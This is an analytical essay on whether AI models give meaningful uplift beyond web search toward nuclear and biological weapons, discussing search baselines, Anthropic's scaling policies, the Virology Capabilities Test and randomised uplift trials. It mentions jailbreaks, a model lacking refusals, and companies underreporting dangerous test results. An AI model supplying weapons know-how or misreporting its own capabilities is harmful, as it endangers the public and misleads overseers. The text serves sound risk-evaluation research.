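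It is uncertain whether their design would have worked. Dobson remembered a senior weapons designer, James Frank, telling them that it would have made an explosion "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), argues against citing the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design. Two reviewers at the laboratory checked the design with computer programs that the young physicists lacked, and got different numbers. They thought the designers' confidence in the size of the explosion was unwarranted, but censors have removed most of their reasons.

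Wellerstein also wrote that the laboratory's summary report didn't imply that anyone except the designers expected the bomb to work. Records that the Archive published in 2025 suggest otherwise. Frank told officials at briefings that the experiment had succeeded, and a State Department notice called the design "workable". But Frank had edited the summary report, and the notice was an invitation to a briefing, so neither is independent evidence. The experiment shows that capable people could get as far as a detailed design using public sources, but not that the design was right.

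When an official asked, Frank also suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it. He said the laboratory was strict in choosing its staff, and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. He thought passing on knowledge and understanding was much harder than handing over a few pieces of paper, because so much of the work depends on tacit knowledge. The three had also produced only a paper design. An appendix to the report estimated that the plants to make the nuclear material would cost about $60 million, and that running them would take about $10 million a year and several hundred people.

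When the Department of Energy released the records, its reviewers removed every bibliographic entry for the public works that the three had read. Anyone could have looked up these books and articles, so the reviewers apparently thought the selection itself would help someone. This is the same claim the government made about compilation in 1979, applied to a reading list. However, the removals show only what cautious officials believed, and the Archive thinks they probably censored too much elsewhere in the records.

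### The argument that a determined person gains nothing

Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, acknowledged that some people think models "only provide information that could be found via search". The argument for that view rests on more than the size of the internet.

A language model learns mostly from text that people can also read. A serious group has time to find the same material itself, and it can divide the reading among its members or hire a specialist. For a project that needs a $60 million plant, the salaries of three young physicists are a small expense, and a machine that cut their work from three years to three weeks would have saved very little of the total cost. Text can't supply what is scarce in such a project, which is materials, equipment and hands-on skill.

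A compiled answer also doesn't clearly help a weaker searcher. Someone who can't tell a good page from a bad one also can't tell whether the model chose the good one. If the task continues in a workshop or laboratory, someone who couldn't get through the reading will probably get stuck there. By this argument, the effort of searching stops few people who could have done the later work.

Refusing to repeat public text also has drawbacks. The court order against *The Progressive* prompted other people to gather and publish the same material. Students and journalists are worse off when a chatbot won't discuss what is in the library.

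### The argument that assembly is the hard part

People who count assembling public facts as added help say that "public" describes the facts but leaves out most of the work of using them. Restoring an old motorcycle is a harmless example. The workshop manual may be filed under the name of a company that no longer exists, and only one of its two editions fits the engine. The manual is in German and describes each repair without saying which to do first. The most helpful forum post contains a misprinted measurement. All of this is public, but an inexperienced owner may still never get the engine running. A model that finds the right edition, translates it, puts the repairs in order and corrects the misprint has done most of the skilled reading, although it has added no new fact.

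The history supports this argument. The French physicists lost a year because they were missing one idea, and the graduate students who took up their professor's challenge never produced a working design despite having a university library. Warren noted that once somebody has learned the basic concepts, "the remainder of the process may easily follow." This partly answers the objection about weak searchers, because many people can follow instructions they could not have written.

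Saved time also changes who makes an attempt. Suppose 10,000 people have considered some harmful project. Ten of them would read for three years to get started, and 1,000 would spend a weekend on it. If a model shortens the reading to a weekend, the first ten learn only what they could have learned without it, but the number who complete the reading rises from 10 to 1,000. An evaluator who tests only determined people will report no uplift and miss this change. OpenAI has worried about the less determined group. In June 2025 its executives expected coming models to raise the risk of biological weapons, particularly in the hands of people who don't really understand what they are doing, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

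How many of the 990 newcomers matter depends on what they have to do after reading. Almost none will get further if the next step is running a plant with hundreds of employees, but nearly all can send a fraudulent email. The convenience argument is therefore strongest for tasks that are mostly reading and writing, and weakest for weapons that need an industry to produce. Biological weapons are harder to place because they can require only modest equipment but still demand considerable practical skill.

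Time has some value even to determined people. A country that would have built the bomb anyway may build it years earlier, and Warren thought this could matter.

### Ten steps in a row

Some of this disagreement comes down to arithmetic. Suppose that a task has ten necessary steps, that all the information for each step is public, and that a person working from search results gets any one step right 80% of the time. If the steps are independent and errors go unnoticed, the chance of getting the whole task right is

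0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

So nearly nine out of ten such people fail, although an evaluator who looked up each step separately would have found all ten. Even when every step is public, a person may not be able to complete the whole procedure. To have an even chance of completing all ten steps, the person would need to get each one right about 93% of the time.

By the same arithmetic, the result depends heavily on the model's accuracy. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time raises the chance of overall success from 11% to 35%. One that is right 70% of the time lowers it to 3%, about a quarter of the chance from searching alone. Nikolić and colleagues found that some jailbreaks reduce accuracy by far more than ten percentage points, so a jailbroken model could easily leave the user less likely to succeed than searching alone would.

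The assumption that steps are independent is unrealistic, mainly because someone who is good at one step will probably be good at the others. Suppose half of the searchers get each step right 95% of the time and the other half 65%. The average is still 80%, but 60% of the stronger group and only about 1% of the weaker group complete all ten steps, or 31% overall. A calculation from the average alone would have given 11%. If an analyst knows only that each step succeeds 80% of the time, the chance of completing all ten could be anywhere from zero, if different people fail at different steps, to 80%, if the same people fail at all of them.

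The same model can also hurt the stronger group and help the weaker one. If everyone copies a model that is right 80% of the time on each step, and its errors are independent, the stronger group's chance of success falls from 60% to 11%, while the weaker group's rises from 1.3% to 11%, about eight times as high. In practice the stronger group would check the answers and lose less. A model can therefore be useless to the physicists at Livermore and still matter for someone with far less training.

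The other assumption, that errors go unnoticed, is also too strict. The table shows what happens if a person notices half of the errors and retries those steps once, with the same chance of success.

| Chance of getting a step right | All ten right, no errors noticed | All ten right, half noticed and retried once |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 11% |
| 80% | 11% | 28% |
| 90% | 35% | 57% |

A user of the 70% model who catches half of its errors does as well as a careless searcher. But an equally careful searcher reaches 28%, so the weaker model is still the worse choice. A fair comparison has to assume that the model's user and the searcher do the same amount of checking.

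Some errors are very hard to notice. The Livermore physicists could not run the programs that later gave different numbers, and they had nobody to point out their mistakes. A model may also repeat a mistake when asked again, for instance if it learned the mistake from a widely copied page, and retrying would then help less than the table shows.

A model's speed can make up for its lower reliability. Four independent attempts with a 3% chance each give about an 11% chance that at least one succeeds, the same as one attempt with the better method. A user whose model is less reliable but more than four times as fast could therefore have a better chance of success in the same time, provided that failed attempts use few resources, are safe and are easy to recognise. That may be true of a computer program, which either runs or doesn't. It is much less likely to be true of a physical process that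 uses up scarce material or injures the person attempting it.

### Systems that search the web and write reports

An ordinary chatbot answers from what it absorbed in training, so "assembling public facts" is partly a figure of speech. Newer systems look facts up and put them together, much as the three physicists did in the library. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which covers the product's safety testing, describes a system that searches the web in many steps, reads large amounts of text, images and PDFs, and changes direction according to what it finds. The system can also read a user's own files and run code to analyse data.

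A few months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) described a successor that still does multi-step research and writes long reports, and can also operate its own browser, run code in a terminal and access services such as a user's online files.

OpenAI's risk ratings rose over the same months. The company had rated deep research "Medium" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but it treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology. *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, takes the "High" rating to mean that OpenAI saw a risk of meaningful help to novices. There is little evidence that better compiling caused the rise. OpenAI said that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could give novices such help and that it was acting out of caution. An outside review of the system card, *ChatGPT Agent*, concluded that the agent performed about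 as well on OpenAI's tests as earlier models such as o3.

OpenAI's later statements are firmer about some models. *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* reports that the test results themselves for a specialised biology model released in 2026 met the threshold for High in biology and chemistry, but not the one for Critical. That model had extra training on biological data, so its results can't show how much of its performance comes from compiling public pages. *GPT-5.6 August Update* says only that OpenAI is "treating" its general models of August 2026 as High.

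In *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) judged research agents' reports to be more coherent and more technically detailed than answers from the same models working alone. They did not compare these reports with what a person could write using a search engine.

An AI-written report may cite a public page for every sentence even though no single page matches the whole report. An evaluator who checked each sentence separately would then find no added help, while one who looked for a single matching page would find a great deal. A similar disagreement could arise under a California law on AI, whose test depends on whether information is public in a "substantially similar form".

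Neither method measures the help directly, but a trial with three groups could. The first group would get a browser, the second a browser and a list of the pages the agent used, and the third the finished report. All three would have the same amount of time for the same harmless task, and experts would grade the results for accuracy. The second group's lead over the first would show how much the agent helped by finding and selecting sources. The third group's lead over the second would show how much it helped by ordering, translating and correcting them, and would be negative if the agent introduced more errors than it removed.

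## Tests for information missing from Google and textbooks

A model can improve on a search engine by helping someone assemble public facts, or by supplying knowledge that no search engine or textbook contains. Requiring the second is a stricter standard, which Anthropic has invoked since 2023 in testimony, company policy and a description of a rival's model. It is hard to apply because an evaluator has to show that something is absent from a very large body of text.

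### From Senate testimony to company policy

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified before a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he wrote that some steps in using biology to cause harm involve knowledge that "cannot be found on Google or in textbooks" and that requires a high level of specialised expertise. At the hearing, he spoke more narrowly of steps in "bioweapons production", according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023).

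Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether language models could fill in the harder steps. They found that models could fill in some, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, Amodei wrote that there was a substantial risk that models would be able to supply all the missing pieces in two to three years unless developers added safeguards.

He treats a weapons project as a series of steps, only some of which public sources explain. A model that supplies the missing steps could matter far more than one that repeats public information. But people may also fail at the public steps. If one step in the earlier ten-step example were missing from public sources, a person with an 80% chance of getting each of the other nine right would complete all nine only about 13% of the time. A model that supplied the missing step perfectly would raise the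 chance of overall success from zero to about 13%. To raise it much further, the model would also have to help with the public steps.

The senators had no way to check which knowledge was missing. Amodei described the findings only in general terms and offered private briefings. He did not name the steps or say who had looked for them and for how long. The secrecy had an obvious reason, since a list of what public sources lack would show an attacker what to look for, but it also meant that the public had to take the central claim on trust.

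Two months later, Anthropic (2023) adopted the comparison in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels with stricter precautions at each higher level. A model could reach level 3 by substantially increasing the risk of deliberate catastrophe relative to "today's baseline level of risk" from sources such as search engines and textbooks. The company's announcement called these sources "non-AI baselines".

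Under this policy, a model could reach level 3 without supplying unsearchable information, because lowering an attacker's costs could be enough. Level 2 included models that gave dangerous information a person could not easily find elsewhere, but gave it too unreliably to raise the risk much. Anthropic estimated that Claude 2 sometimes did this, so the company considered a model safe enough to sell in 2023 even though it occasionally passed the "not on Google" test.

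Later versions changed the comparison considerably.

| Version of the policy | What the model is compared with | Who the attacker is |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Search engines and textbooks, leaving out other advanced AI systems | Probably non-state attackers at first |
| 2.2, May 2025 | "2023-level online resources" | People with funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start |
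| 3.0, February 2026 | No stated baseline in the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons | People with basic technical training or, for novel weapons, teams such as those with expert backing |
| 3.4, July 2026, novel weapons only | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | A well-funded team that would otherwise need a world-leading specialist |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines the searcher most exactly of these, specifying the person's skill, money and time, and the date of the sources. Its working year of 2,000 hours is 12,000 times as long as the ten minutes that HarmBench allowed for each request, so evaluators using the two baselines could easily reach opposite verdicts on the same answer. The policy defines a threshold more than it describes a test, because no evaluator can give volunteers the web of 2023 for a year. Anthropic conceded in a footnote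 that the comparison was "hard to make in practice".

The fixed date keeps the baseline from changing over time, but it doesn't settle whether the baseline includes chatbots, several of which were already online in 2023. For novel weapons, the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July includes the best AI models of 2023, reversing the company's 2023 decision to exclude other advanced AI. The practical difference is probably small if models of that period were as unreliable as Amodei testified.

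In 2023 Anthropic refused to lower a model's level merely because another company's model was equally dangerous, since that could start a "race to the bottom". In the 2025 version, it kept the fixed baseline for deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold, but reserved the right to relax the required safeguards if another developer crossed it without comparable protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

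Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the search comparison from its main thresholds. The lower threshold now covers systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use existing kinds of weapons, but it does not state a baseline for that help. In May 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons to depend on whether a model can replace one of a small number of leading specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide. This may be closer to Amodei's original worry than the phrase about Google was. Somebody usually has the knowledge that is missing from the web and textbooks, and an attacker without the model would have to recruit that person.

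### The claim about DeepSeek

Amodei used the phrase again in February 2025, in an interview with the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk. The Chinese company DeepSeek had recently released R1, a strong reasoning model that anyone could download. Anthropic had run its national security tests on DeepSeek's models. These tests check whether a model can produce information about biological weapons that "can't be found on Google or can't be easily found in textbooks". Amodei said DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever against generating this information".

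He immediately added, "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way," but he thought they might become so later that year or the next.

Amodei claimed both that the model did not refuse and that the information was rare. Outsiders could check the first claim fairly easily, because DeepSeek had published the weights and other researchers could send the model dangerous requests and count how many it declined. Whether the information was rare depends on the questions, which Amodei did not describe in the interview. He did not say how many there were, who had searched for the answers, how long they had searched or how closely a web page had to match. He also gave no scores for DeepSeek or the models it was compared with. It is unclear whether Anthropic has published these details elsewhere.

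DeepSeek offered no figures to compare with Anthropic's. In a June 2025 review of eight developers, Epoch AI found no public information on whether DeepSeek had tested its models for biological risk. Epoch AI also noted that outsiders rarely learn how one company's model performs on another company's private tests.

A model that never refuses may still give wrong answers. Suppose one model refuses 95 of 100 questions and knows the answers to 60, while a second refuses none and knows 20. If refusals are unrelated to knowledge, the first model gives 3 correct answers and the second gives 20, so the second looks more dangerous. A jailbreak that removes the first model's refusals without reducing its accuracy raises its total to 60 and reverses the order. Amodei ranked DeepSeek's model last for its lack of blocks, but a model without blocks could know either more or less than the others.

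Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, reports in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (2025) that Anthropic found DeepSeek's model had few if any guardrails, but he adds that it was not yet highly capable in this domain. He also points out that Anthropic had some incentive to make the claim about guardrails. DeepSeek was a competitor, and in the same interview Amodei argued for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. Amodei's caveat about the model's limited capability went against that interest, which makes it more credible. Adler's summary relies on what Anthropic's leaders said, so it does not independently confirm the test.

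The lack of refusals matters mainly because of the models that could come later. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would give significant help with biological weapons. Adler worried about a downloadable model with the same ability and no guardrails. An attacker could use it without a jailbreak, and its developer could not add effective restrictions after release.

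### A virology test written to defeat search

Outsiders have much more to examine with the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, led its development. The test measures how well a person or model can troubleshoot complicated virology lab work. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52* describes this as practical knowledge that could speed up infectious disease research but could also help someone cause harm.

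Virologists wrote questions about practical problems, aiming for answers that were not on the internet, and other specialists reviewed the questions. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes tests of a model called Beam, the question set excludes explicitly hazardous material and contains 279 questions, 172 of which require interpreting an image. In a typical question, then, the test-taker sees a result as it might appear in the laboratory and has to work out what went wrong.

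The human baseline was unusually demanding because virologists answered questions in their own specialties with internet access. They averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8%, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Epoch AI gives the same two averages. o3 also outscored 94% of the virologists when compared with each one on questions in that person's specialty.

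The virologists' score of 22.1% is low partly because of the test's format. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker has to select every correct one and no incorrect ones. If a question had five statements and errors were independent, a person who judged 74% of statements correctly would get about 22% of the questions right. o3's score of 43.8% would correspond to judging 85% of statements correctly, so o3 could score about twice as high as the virologists while being only 11 percentage points more accurate on each statement. All-or-nothing marking is reasonable for laboratory work, where one wrong correction can spoil an experiment.

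The format may also explain why scores from similar tests look inconsistent. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports an average human score of 40% on 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio. Epoch AI notes that models find VCT's select-all format harder than ordinary multiple choice or open-ended answers. The same may be true of people, so the 40% average doesn't mean that OpenAI's experts were better. A model's score is comparable only with a human score on the same questions in the same format.

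*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, running each model ten times on each of eight sets of biology questions. The top score on VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled over that period, and o3 did about twice as well as expert virologists.

More recent sources indicate that models outperform experts, but are less clear about the margin. In testimony to the US House of Representatives in December 2025, Pannu (2025) cited VCT as evidence that some language models now outperform expert virologists. *Beam Model Technical Report* places Beam among the highest-performing models on the text-only questions, on which experts scored 21.1%. Given the earlier trend, the best models of 2026 probably score well above o3's 43.8%, which is better treated as a historical figure than as the current limit.

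### What a virologist with a browser can establish

The 22.1% score reflects both what the virologists already knew and what they found online. Testing some of them without internet access would show how much searching added. If both groups scored about 22%, searching would have added almost nothing on these questions. If the offline group scored 5%, searching would account for most of the correct answers, and the questions would be easier to answer by searching than intended.

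VCT's comparison is stricter than HarmBench's, which counted only pages that contained the finished answer. VCT's searchers were specialists who knew which terms to use and could work out an answer from incomplete sources. Their low scores show that the questions were hard even with internet access. Someone without their training would presumably do worse with the same access, though a longer search could raise anyone's score.

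But VCT tests a model working alone, so it doesn't measure uplift, the help a novice would get from the model. Its questions describe problems that a virologist has already recognised, whereas a novice in a laboratory would have to notice that something had gone wrong, decide which details matter and describe them. The image questions may narrow this gap, because a novice could photograph a result without understanding it. The novice would still have to carry out the advice and catch its errors, and o3 scored 43.8%, which means more than half of its answers were at least partly wrong.

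A model that learned mostly from public text can still answer some questions whose answers are not on the internet. It may combine facts from many papers, none of which addresses the problem directly, or reason from general principles, as a good virologist would. It may also have learned from books or articles that a search engine doesn't rank highly or show in full. The explanation affects how to interpret VCT results. If the model combined public papers, VCT is measuring a difficult form of the assembly discussed earlier, and a correct answer does not show that the model knows any fact missing from public sources.

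### Tacit knowledge in words and in the hands

Pannu describes VCT as covering fundamental, tacit and visual knowledge. Success on the tacit part is possible because people can put some practical know-how into words, even though they seldom write it down. For example, a baker can tell an apprentice that the dough tore because it needed more water, even if no cookbook mentions the problem. A sentence can't convey other know-how, such as how properly kneaded dough feels.

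VCT can test the first kind of know-how because that kind can be put into questions and answers. o3's score is good evidence that a language model can have a fair amount of it. This weakens the simple argument that AI can't acquire practical knowledge because it isn't in the literature.

Sceptics usually stress physical skill. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes the researcher Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who found that each stage of a biological weapons project needs different, highly trained experts. She accepted that AI might one day replace some of their work, but argued that it could not reproduce the wisdom that comes from working in a laboratory. Such skill is especially important in biology, she said, "because of the fragility of the raw material". A written test cannot refute her argument because it involves no laboratory work.

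Epoch AI calls this physical skill somatic tacit knowledge and agrees that written tests generally miss it, but doubts that the gap is decisive. Expert virologists who discuss the risks of synthetic viruses treat physical skill as important, but don't seem to consider it much more important than other obstacles. Someone who thinks that tacit knowledge in general is the main barrier should therefore be somewhat more worried when models do well on VCT, because part of that barrier is lower than it seemed.

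### Epoch AI's criticism and the replies

More broadly, Epoch AI objects that developers rely heavily on written tests whose relation to real attacks is uncertain. Sets of automatically graded questions made up about 40% of the biological risk evaluations that Anthropic reported, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI considers VCT the most informative of the three most common sets. The other two are WMDP, which mostly asks for textbook-style knowledge, and LAB-Bench. One section of LAB-Bench asks the model to spot artificial errors inserted into published laboratory procedures, but a real attacker could look up the correct procedure.

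Removing searchable questions from a test doesn't necessarily make it harder for a model. For the 2025 *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, OpenAI turned 108 of the altered procedures into open-ended questions about errors and gave them to 19 scientists with doctorates. The median scientist scored 42%, and every model tested scored lower. In the same card, every model beat the average human on SecureBio's virology questions, which are troubleshooting questions from specialists. The human groups and the formats differed, so the two results can't be compared exactly.

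Epoch AI also argues that low scores are more informative than high ones, because a model that fails the questions is unlikely to add much risk, while one that passes may or may not be able to help an amateur. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model has a 10% chance of being able to substantially help a novice. A model with that ability would beat the experts 95% of the time, and a model without it would beat them half the time. A low score would then reduce the 10% to about 1%, while a high score would raise it only to 17%. Once nearly every new model beats the experts, the test almost always gives the less informative result.

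Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described VCT as saturated because the model exceeded the human baseline. Epoch AI thinks this was probably a mistake, since the best score was then 43.8% and flawed questions were unlikely to account for most of the missed ones. It acknowledges that the questions are so specialised that experts may not always agree on the answers. Some of the virologists' errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements with the answer key, in which case their 22.1% score understates their competence.

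The other main objection concerns equipment. Epoch AI cites virologists who say that making synthetic viruses requires well-equipped laboratories, which are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Existing tests barely address this. One possible reply is that an attacker may not need such a laboratory. Another is that many people already have access to one, in which case evaluators should worry about people such as laboratory workers with some training but no specialised knowledge of viruses. They already have the space, tools and some manual skill, so the written advice that VCT measures might be what they lack.

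Supporters of VCT also argue for precaution. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, public models had outscored experts many months before the test was ready to show it. The post therefore calls for more rigorous testing before release, and for limiting unsafeguarded models to researchers at institutions that meet biosafety standards. This argument holds even if the link between test scores and attacks remains uncertain. Epoch AI is more sceptical but reaches a similar conclusion. It found no strong evidence that models enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but judged Anthropic largely justified in strengthening its protections because the evidence could not rule out the danger.

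Physical trials would address more of the objections but would not settle them. Epoch AI expects that such trials could exaggerate a model's help if the task were too easy or if the organisers supplied a laboratory that an attacker would struggle to obtain. The trials could understate that help if they were much shorter than a real attempt or if the volunteers were less determined than an attacker.

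According to Epoch AI, companies may also have an incentive to test their own models too little or to underreport what they find, because bad results create extra work and delay. Anthropic had the opposite incentive in the DeepSeek case, since it was reporting on a competitor. Independent evaluators would reduce both problems, but Epoch AI notes that they often don't get access to the newest models before release.

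### When the answers spread online

A question written so that internet searches can't answer it may later become answerable that way if someone posts the answers, a virologist publishes a paper on the same laboratory problem, or search engines change. A claim that information is missing from Google therefore applies to a particular date.

If a random 30% of VCT's answers leaked, and anyone who saw a leaked answer always got that question right, the effect on the 2025 scores would depend on who had access to the leaked answers.

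| Who benefits from the leak | Virologists with internet | Model | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (before the leak) | 22.1% | 43.8% | 21.7 points |
| Both | 45.5% | 60.7% | 15.2 points |
| Only the model, through its training data | 22.1% | 60.7% | 38.6 points |
| Only the virologists, through search | 45.5% | 43.8% | −1.7 points |

The model understands virology equally well in all four rows. The third row describes an evaluator who compares a model trained after the leak with the virologists' 2025 score. That evaluator would report a large improvement that came from memorised answers.

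OpenAI takes precautions against this in the virology test described in *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*. The 350 questions are unpublished, which should keep them out of training data. When models are allowed to browse, OpenAI blocks a list of websites, runs an automated check for cheating and has people review every flagged case. The blocklist could still miss a copy of the questions on an unfamiliar forum.

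Leaked test answers make a measurement worse, but the spread of the underlying knowledge changes what a model adds. Suppose a technique was missing from the web in 2023, a journal published it in 2025, and a model explains it in 2026. The model has added the technique compared with the web of 2023, but little beyond convenience compared with the web of 2026. Anthropic wrote in the first version of the policy that a model's level might fall if dangerous information became more widely available. Under the fixed 2023 baseline that replaced this approach, the journal article would make no difference.

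Pages written by chatbots make this harder still. If a user jailbreaks a model and posts the answer on a public forum, a search engine can find it, and a later evaluator might count the same answer as already available. Anthropic partly anticipated this in its 2023 policy, which excluded the effects of other companies' language models from the spread of information but did not mention answers from Anthropic's own models. Unless evaluators record when a page appeared and where its content came from, they can mistake a later jailbreak for a harmless one because an earlier jailbreak put the answer online.

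Keeping the questions secret prevents leaks but stops outsiders from checking that the answers can't be found by searching, which is the problem with the DeepSeek claim. An independent body could instead hold the questions and run them on models from every company. Each year it could give a sample to new searchers with a fixed time limit, then publish the date, the searchers' qualifications and the share they answered, without revealing the questions. If the gap between the models and the searchers narrowed, the sample would show how much of the change came from searchers finding more answers.

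## Trials whose control group has only the internet

The Virology Capabilities Test compared models with virologists but did not show how much a model would help someone who used it. To find out, researchers recruit people of similar skill, split them at random and give everyone the same task. Some are allowed to use the web and an AI model. The rest, the internet-only group, are allowed to use only the web, and their results are the search baseline. Trials of this kind on biological weapons appeared in early 2024, soon after critics had faulted an exercise that lacked an internet-only group.

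### From a hackathon to the RAND teams

In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) describe a hackathon where participants tried to discover how someone could obtain and release a reconstructed pandemic influenza virus. Participants put openly malicious requests to two versions of Llama 2, a model whose weights anyone could download. The "Base" version had its safeguards, and the "Spicy" version had been trained further to remove them. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of future, more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however well developers safeguarded the models.

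Critics objected that nobody had tried the task with only a search engine. Comparing versions of the model with and without safeguards shows what the safeguards blocked, but not how much the model helps beyond what people could find online.

Three months later, the research institute RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), in which 12 teams of three researchers played hostile groups planning an attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had one of two language models from summer 2023. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks.

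Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the written plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (no discernible flaws) for both biological and operational feasibility. The study combined the two kinds of score into a measure of viability:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

A plan that scored 9 for biology and 1 for operations would get 3, although its ordinary average is 5. A model that improved only the science would therefore do little to raise the score of a plan with hopeless logistics.

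The study found no statistically significant difference in viability between plans made with and without a model. According to the news site DailyAI, the plans made with models were slightly less viable. The models produced some troubling answers, but Mouton and colleagues judged that these "generally mirror information readily available on the internet".

Gopal and colleagues warned that released models would spread the means to cause a pandemic, while RAND found that models did not measurably help people plan an attack. The two conclusions are compatible, because the warning was about future models and RAND's finding was about those of 2023. But only RAND's design, with its internet-only control group, could have shown that a model's alarming answers gave planners little they could not already get.

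RAND's internet-only teams represent fairly capable planners. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models. The rules excluded printed material, the dark web and anything not in English, so the teams' sources were narrower than a real group's. The three physicists at Livermore had relied heavily on a library. Limiting the control group's sources usually makes a model look more useful, so the rules are unlikely to explain why RAND found no uplift.

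RAND ran three extra teams with different backgrounds, two of which had little experience of either biology or language models. All three could use a model, so there was no internet-only team to compare with the two inexperienced ones. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether models help novices more than they help experienced researchers.

### Whether "not significant" means "no effect"

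The title of an Effective Altruism Forum summary of the RAND study begins *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of*. The text more carefully describes the two sets of plans as "statistically indistinguishable", meaning that chance alone could plausibly produce a difference as large as the one between them.

RAND's trial could easily have missed a real difference, because it compared teams and only four of them had no model. With four teams against eight, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.9 times the standard deviation, the typical spread between teams. If that spread were one point on the nine-point scale, the trial would usually miss a full-point improvement in the plans. Mouton and colleagues thought that differences in the teams' skills and approaches probably mattered much more than access to a model, and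 recommended using more teams.

OpenAI's study, published the same month, led to a public argument about this. In *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation*, Patwardhan and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4. Participants answered questions about stages of creating a biological threat, and graders marked the answers out of ten. With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher among the experts and 0.25 among the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

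The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, replied that a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that GPT-4 had no effect. He also objected to OpenAI's correction for multiple comparisons. When researchers test many outcomes, some are likely to look significant by chance, so they often require stronger evidence for each one. This reduces false positives but makes real effects easier to miss.

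A rough calculation supports his first point. Suppose, for illustration, that experts' scores had a standard deviation of two points. With about 25 experts in each group, a true gain of 0.88 points would reach statistical significance only about one time in three, or about one time in ten if the researchers corrected for ten comparisons. On the same assumption, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to two points out of ten.

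That range also means that the 0.88-point gain is not established. OpenAI's phrase "at most a mild uplift" is too confident if the data could fit a gain of two points, though OpenAI did not claim that the effect was zero. The safest reading is that GPT-4 probably helped the experts somewhat, but the study was too small to show how much.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether novices could do the physical work, whereas the RAND and OpenAI studies graded what people wrote. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

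Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five harmless tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers gave them goals and a list of supplies that included irrelevant items, but no instructions beyond safety training. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample had come from.

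The internet-only group could use search engines, YouTube, scientific databases, preprints, online courses and textbooks. They could read forums and social media but not post. The organisers blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask an outsider for help, and they also blocked AI tools, including the AI-written overviews in search results. This group represents a motivated beginner with a good laboratory, plenty of time and nobody to ask.

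| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 |
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 |
| Cells, DNA and virus all completed | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Some of these percentages are not in the paper's main text but follow from the differences and ratios it gives.

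The bottom row shows the main outcome, which the team chose in advance. Only nine people completed all three core tasks, five in the internet-only group and four in the model group. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with models to 7 points better, so the trial rules out a very large gain in completion but not a moderate one.

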